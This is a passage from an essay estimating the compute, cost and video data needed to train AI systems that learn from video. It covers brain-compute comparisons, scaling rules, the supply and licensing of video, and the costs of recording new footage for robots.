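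One reason is that artificial networks need far more examples. Carlsmith notes that the image classifier ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go against itself during training. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero became better than any person, so the comparison exaggerates how many games it needed to reach human level.

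Training compute is about 6ND, so for a model of fixed size it grows in proportion to experience. A person is awake for roughly 175,000 hours by the age of 30. The table assumes that a machine does as much computing per hour of experience as a person, but needs more hours.

| Experience needed, compared with a person | Hours of experience | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 175,000 | 10^24 | $1.4 million |
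| 1,000 times | 175 million | 10^27 | $1.4 billion |
| 100,000 times | 17.5 billion | 10^29 | $140 billion |

The last row is plausible, because text models have trained on over 100,000 times as many words as a four-year-old hears. They also learned far more subjects than a four-year-old knows, so nobody knows how much of that text they needed for ordinary adult competence. Still, a large enough gap in sample efficiency could make an otherwise cheap project too expensive for any company.

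### If evolution's search counts too

A lifetime total also leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the brain before birth. In her 2020 forecast, which drew on Carlsmith's work, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP. She multiplied roughly 10^25 FLOP per second, across all the animals alive at a time, by about 10^16 seconds. At 2026 prices, that much computation would cost more than a billion times the world's yearly economic output.

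Developers almost certainly don't have to repeat evolution's search, though premise 4 would be false if they did. Each animal provides evolution with very little information, essentially how many offspring it leaves, while gradient descent gets a slope for every parameter from every batch of data. Natural selection also acted on many traits besides intelligence, such as digestion and resistance to disease. And engineers can design things deliberately, although their experiments also use compute.

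If Jacob Cannell is right that people acquire most of their abilities by learning within a lifetime, engineers would have to repeat little of evolution's search. If Steve Byrnes is right that this learning depends on inborn training signals, they would have to find something that does the same job, and nobody knows how many experiments that would take. Models that learn from text avoid some of this work because evolved brains produced the text, but a video-only learner gets less of that help.

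### Forecasts from training compute

In 2022, Cannell used the lifetime comparison to make a forecast. In his model, the ability of a brain or network with a reasonably efficient design depends mainly on its total training compute. For a brain, this is operations per second multiplied by the time spent learning. He estimated 10^17 operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human. He thought this order matched how most people would rank their intelligence, and he extended the trend to predict that AI would become as capable as humans between 2026 and 2032.

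Cannell's forecast looks much better than most people would have expected in 2022. By late 2026, AI systems do expert work that few people can do, while robots lag behind, as he also predicted. But GPT-4 passed his compute total for a human in 2023 without reaching human level, so compute was at best a limit on ability. Cannell's model also works much better for large differences in compute than for small ones. It easily separates a bee from a person, whose totals differ by a factor of 100 million, but it can't explain why o3 beat GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining. Training compute also hasn't risen steadily with each release. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, which OpenAI chose not to do.

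Cannell's explanation of human ability also raises a problem for learning from video alone. He thinks people surpassed other animals largely because language let each generation learn from what earlier ones knew. A model with a human's worth of compute, trained only on silent video, would lack that accumulated knowledge and might turn out more like a very clever animal than a person. Cannell doesn't draw this inference himself.

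Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) takes sample efficiency into account. Dewey started from Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing and assumed that a model does about 10 FLOP per parameter in each pass. A model that does one second of a brain's computing per pass then needs 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. He roughly doubled this, because a model trained with an efficient mix of size and data must be larger to match one trained to its limit. He considered the result an upper bound, since most tasks use only part of the brain.

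Dewey expected the largest training runs of the next 20 to 50 years to cost $1 billion to $100 billion and use 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP. He concluded that there was a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the hardest tasks to train. He later acknowledged leaving out the Chinchilla result, which implies that models need more data per parameter.

We can add it by assuming 20 tokens per parameter:

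- The smallest model in his range, with 2 × 10^12 parameters, needs 4 × 10^13 tokens and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's run was already larger.
- A model with 2 × 10^14 parameters, which corresponds to a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second, needs about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. That would cost $7 trillion at 2026 prices.
- The largest needs about 5 × 10^34 FLOP, more than his most expensive future run.

The middle figure is about 5 million times the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP, although both start from the same estimate of the brain's speed. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of examples. The model gets 4 × 10^15 tokens, while a 30-year-old has lived for 10^9 seconds. These forecasts therefore depend less on the brain's speed than on the number of examples a machine needs, which is much harder to estimate.

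Dewey's price assumptions have held up well so far. He put the 2020 price at 10^17 FLOP per dollar and cited a historical tenfold improvement every five to ten years. The 2026 price of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar is within the range that rate implies.

### A budget for a million hours of video

A video learner's costs can also be worked out directly. Suppose each second of video becomes 1,000 tokens. One million hours is then

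10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,000 tokens = 3.6 × 10^12 tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on a million hours of data (3.6 × 10^12 tokens) takes 6 × 10^11 × 3.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and costs about $3 million. A billion hours would take 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP and cost about $3 billion.

Real systems use different numbers of tokens per second of video. V-JEPA 2 uses 512 for video at 256 by 256 pixels and four frames per second. The compressor in the Rubik's Cube experiment kept more detail, at a higher frame rate. It would produce about 1,600 tokens per second if each token held 64 of the compressor's output numbers.

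| Video format | Tokens per second | Cost for 1 million hours | Cost for 1 billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2's blocks, 256 by 256 pixels | 512 | $1.6 million | $1.6 billion |
| The assumed rate | 1,000 | $3.1 million | $3.1 billion |
| The Rubik's Cube compressor | about 1,600 | $5 million | $5 billion |
| V-JEPA 2's blocks, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 8,192 | $25 million | $25 billion |

The last row matters for a learner that has to learn language from what it sees. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each character on a full page gets about 350 pixels, which is enough to read, but this resolution takes 16 times as many tokens as 256 by 256. Audio is much cheaper. At the 80 frames per second that Apple used, a billion hours would cost about $250 million for a model of the same size.

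These figures cover one successful run. They leave out failed runs, smaller experiments, storage and staff.

A model with 100 billion parameters is also too small to make good use of a billion hours. If 100 billion parameters suit a million hours, Tong and colleagues' scaling exponents for vision imply that a thousand times as much video needs a model about 58 times larger. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP and cost about $180 billion. If model size and data should instead grow in equal proportion, as they do for text, the cost would be about $3 trillion. Neither rule has been tested near this scale, but both suggest that a $3 billion run on a billion hours would waste much of the data.

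### How much compute a developer can get

The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). An H100 performs up to about 10^15 FLOP per second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, the site could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, five times the compute of GPT-6 Astra's run. The run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP would take more than six years.

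The compute used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI finds that their cost has grown only 3.5-fold a year, mostly because chips have improved. If a run cost $1.4 billion in 2026 and that trend continued, a run in 2030 would cost about $210 billion, which is a lot even for companies with enormous budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including what it used for serving customers and running experiments as well as training.

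The world's AI computing capacity is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of that capacity will grow about 1.5-fold a year. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in the largest runs since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that contribution to end around 2027. Developers could respond by using more chips at once, but the fivefold trend can't last indefinitely.

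### How much video exists

LeCun estimates that a child takes in roughly as many bytes in its first four years, or 16,000 waking hours, as people upload to YouTube in half an hour. If the two also match in hours, people upload about 32,000 hours of video every hour, or 280 million hours a year. This agrees with YouTube's long-standing figure of more than 500 hours a minute. Seven years of uploads at that rate come to about 2 billion hours, not counting older videos or other platforms. Security cameras and video calls produce a great deal more, but most of it is private or soon deleted.

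A billion hours of video therefore certainly exists, but it is much less clear how much of it would teach a model anything new, because only the platforms can examine the whole collection. Many uploads are copies, still pictures with music, or screen recordings. After the first few hundred similar videos of the same game, thousands more add little. Developers who want a model to learn real physics also have to remove AI-generated video, and that is getting harder. Epoch AI reports that American adults correctly identify images from recent generators only 54% of the time, close to chance.

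The usable share also depends on what the model is meant to learn. For connecting words to objects, training on a tenth of the remarks in the BabyView recordings worked better than training on all of them. For learning how objects move, silent footage of a workshop may be excellent. If 10% of 2 billion hours were usable, 200 million hours would remain, compared with 20 million if only 1% were. Both percentages are guesses, chosen to show how much the total depends on the usable share.

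The supply looks tighter for speech. Matching a text dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes about a billion hours of speech. If half of those 2 billion hours contained continuous speech, that would be just about enough, but it would be in many languages and include much repetition.

### Who controls it, and what the law allows

Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Each can study and filter the videos on its own platforms in ways that outsiders can't. YouTube's terms forbid other companies from downloading videos without permission, so a developer without a large platform may have to license footage, record its own or take a legal risk.

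Copyright usually belongs to the person who made the video, and the platform holds only a licence to use it. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved that right. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether such copying is fair use. Two federal judges in California found in June 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. One of the judges also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Because those cases concerned text, they leave many questions about video unsettled.

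Privacy law restricts the use of recordings even when a developer has a copyright licence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a recognisable face or voice is personal data, and a developer needs a legal basis for using it. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects face scans or voiceprints. These rules matter most for the recordings closest to a child's experience, which capture homes, families and private conversations.

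### Recording new video for robots

Most online video is poorly suited to training robots, because the camera is off to one side and the hands are often out of view. First-person video is better, but the largest collections are small. *ZimaBlue* used 120,000 hours and DreamDojo under 45,000. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on one pass through 120,000 hours, at 1,000 tokens per second of video, would cost only about $370,000.

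Here the recording costs more than the computing. Suppose a company pays $20 for each hour of usable video, including wages, cameras and checking. A million hours would then cost $20 million, over six times the cost of the compute for a training run on them, and would take 500 people a year at 2,000 hours each. A billion hours would cost $20 billion and take 500,000 people a year. The cost could be much lower if people wore cameras during work they already do, though their employers, customers and families would have to agree.

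A company that commissions recordings can also ask people to make mistakes, try unusual tools or repeat an action in different ways, which provides the variety that expert demonstrations lack. A million hours from a few factories would have much less of this variety than a million hours from thousands of homes. The company can also record hand positions, which helped DreamDojo more than learned action codes did.

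Simulation can supply more data without cameras. Dewey expected simulation to add little to the cost of running the model being trained. A simulator records the whole scene, including hidden objects, so developers can train on the kind of information that helped so much with the Rubik's Cube. But a simulator contains only what its designers put into it, and soft, wet or crumbling things are hard to simulate accurately. Video generators cover more of the world, but the best one in the Flip Test got both outcomes right in only 18.3% of pairs. A robot that practised in one would learn some of its mistakes, so simulated data works best alongside real trials that can reveal them.

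### Which runs out first

The answer depends on how much video is usable. The next table is based on assumptions of 1,000 tokens per second, one pass through the data, and model sizes that grow with the data according to Tong and colleagues' exponents.

| Usable video | Best model size | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of using it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 100 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 | $3 million |
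| 20 million hours (1% of 2 billion) | 580 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | $360 million |
| 200 million hours (10%) | 2.2 trillion | 9.7 × 10^27 | $14 billion |
| 2 billion hours (all of it) | 8.7 trillion | 3.7 × 10^29 | $540 billion |

A developer with $10 billion to spend on one run would run out of money slightly before data if 10% of the video is usable and the developer has access to all of it. If only 1% is usable, the data runs out after $360 million of spending, which is less than the lowest cost estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A developer without a platform, limited to a million hours of video, runs out of data after spending $3 million. Chips are rarely the first limit in these cases, since Colossus 2 could complete the $14 billion run in about six months.

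The result is sensitive to those exponents, which come from still images. If models have to grow as fast as the data, using 200 million hours would cost about $120 billion, and money would run out much sooner. Higher resolution would also use up the money sooner, because a video with 16 times as many tokens costs at least 16 times as much. A learner that can learn more from several passes through the same recordings would also need more money and less new data.

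Under almost any of these assumptions, a developer would run out of usable first-person video and recorded speech before running out of money, because the existing collections are small and the compute is comparatively cheap. General video is the only case where a very rich developer might run out of money first, and only if it controls a platform or can license one.
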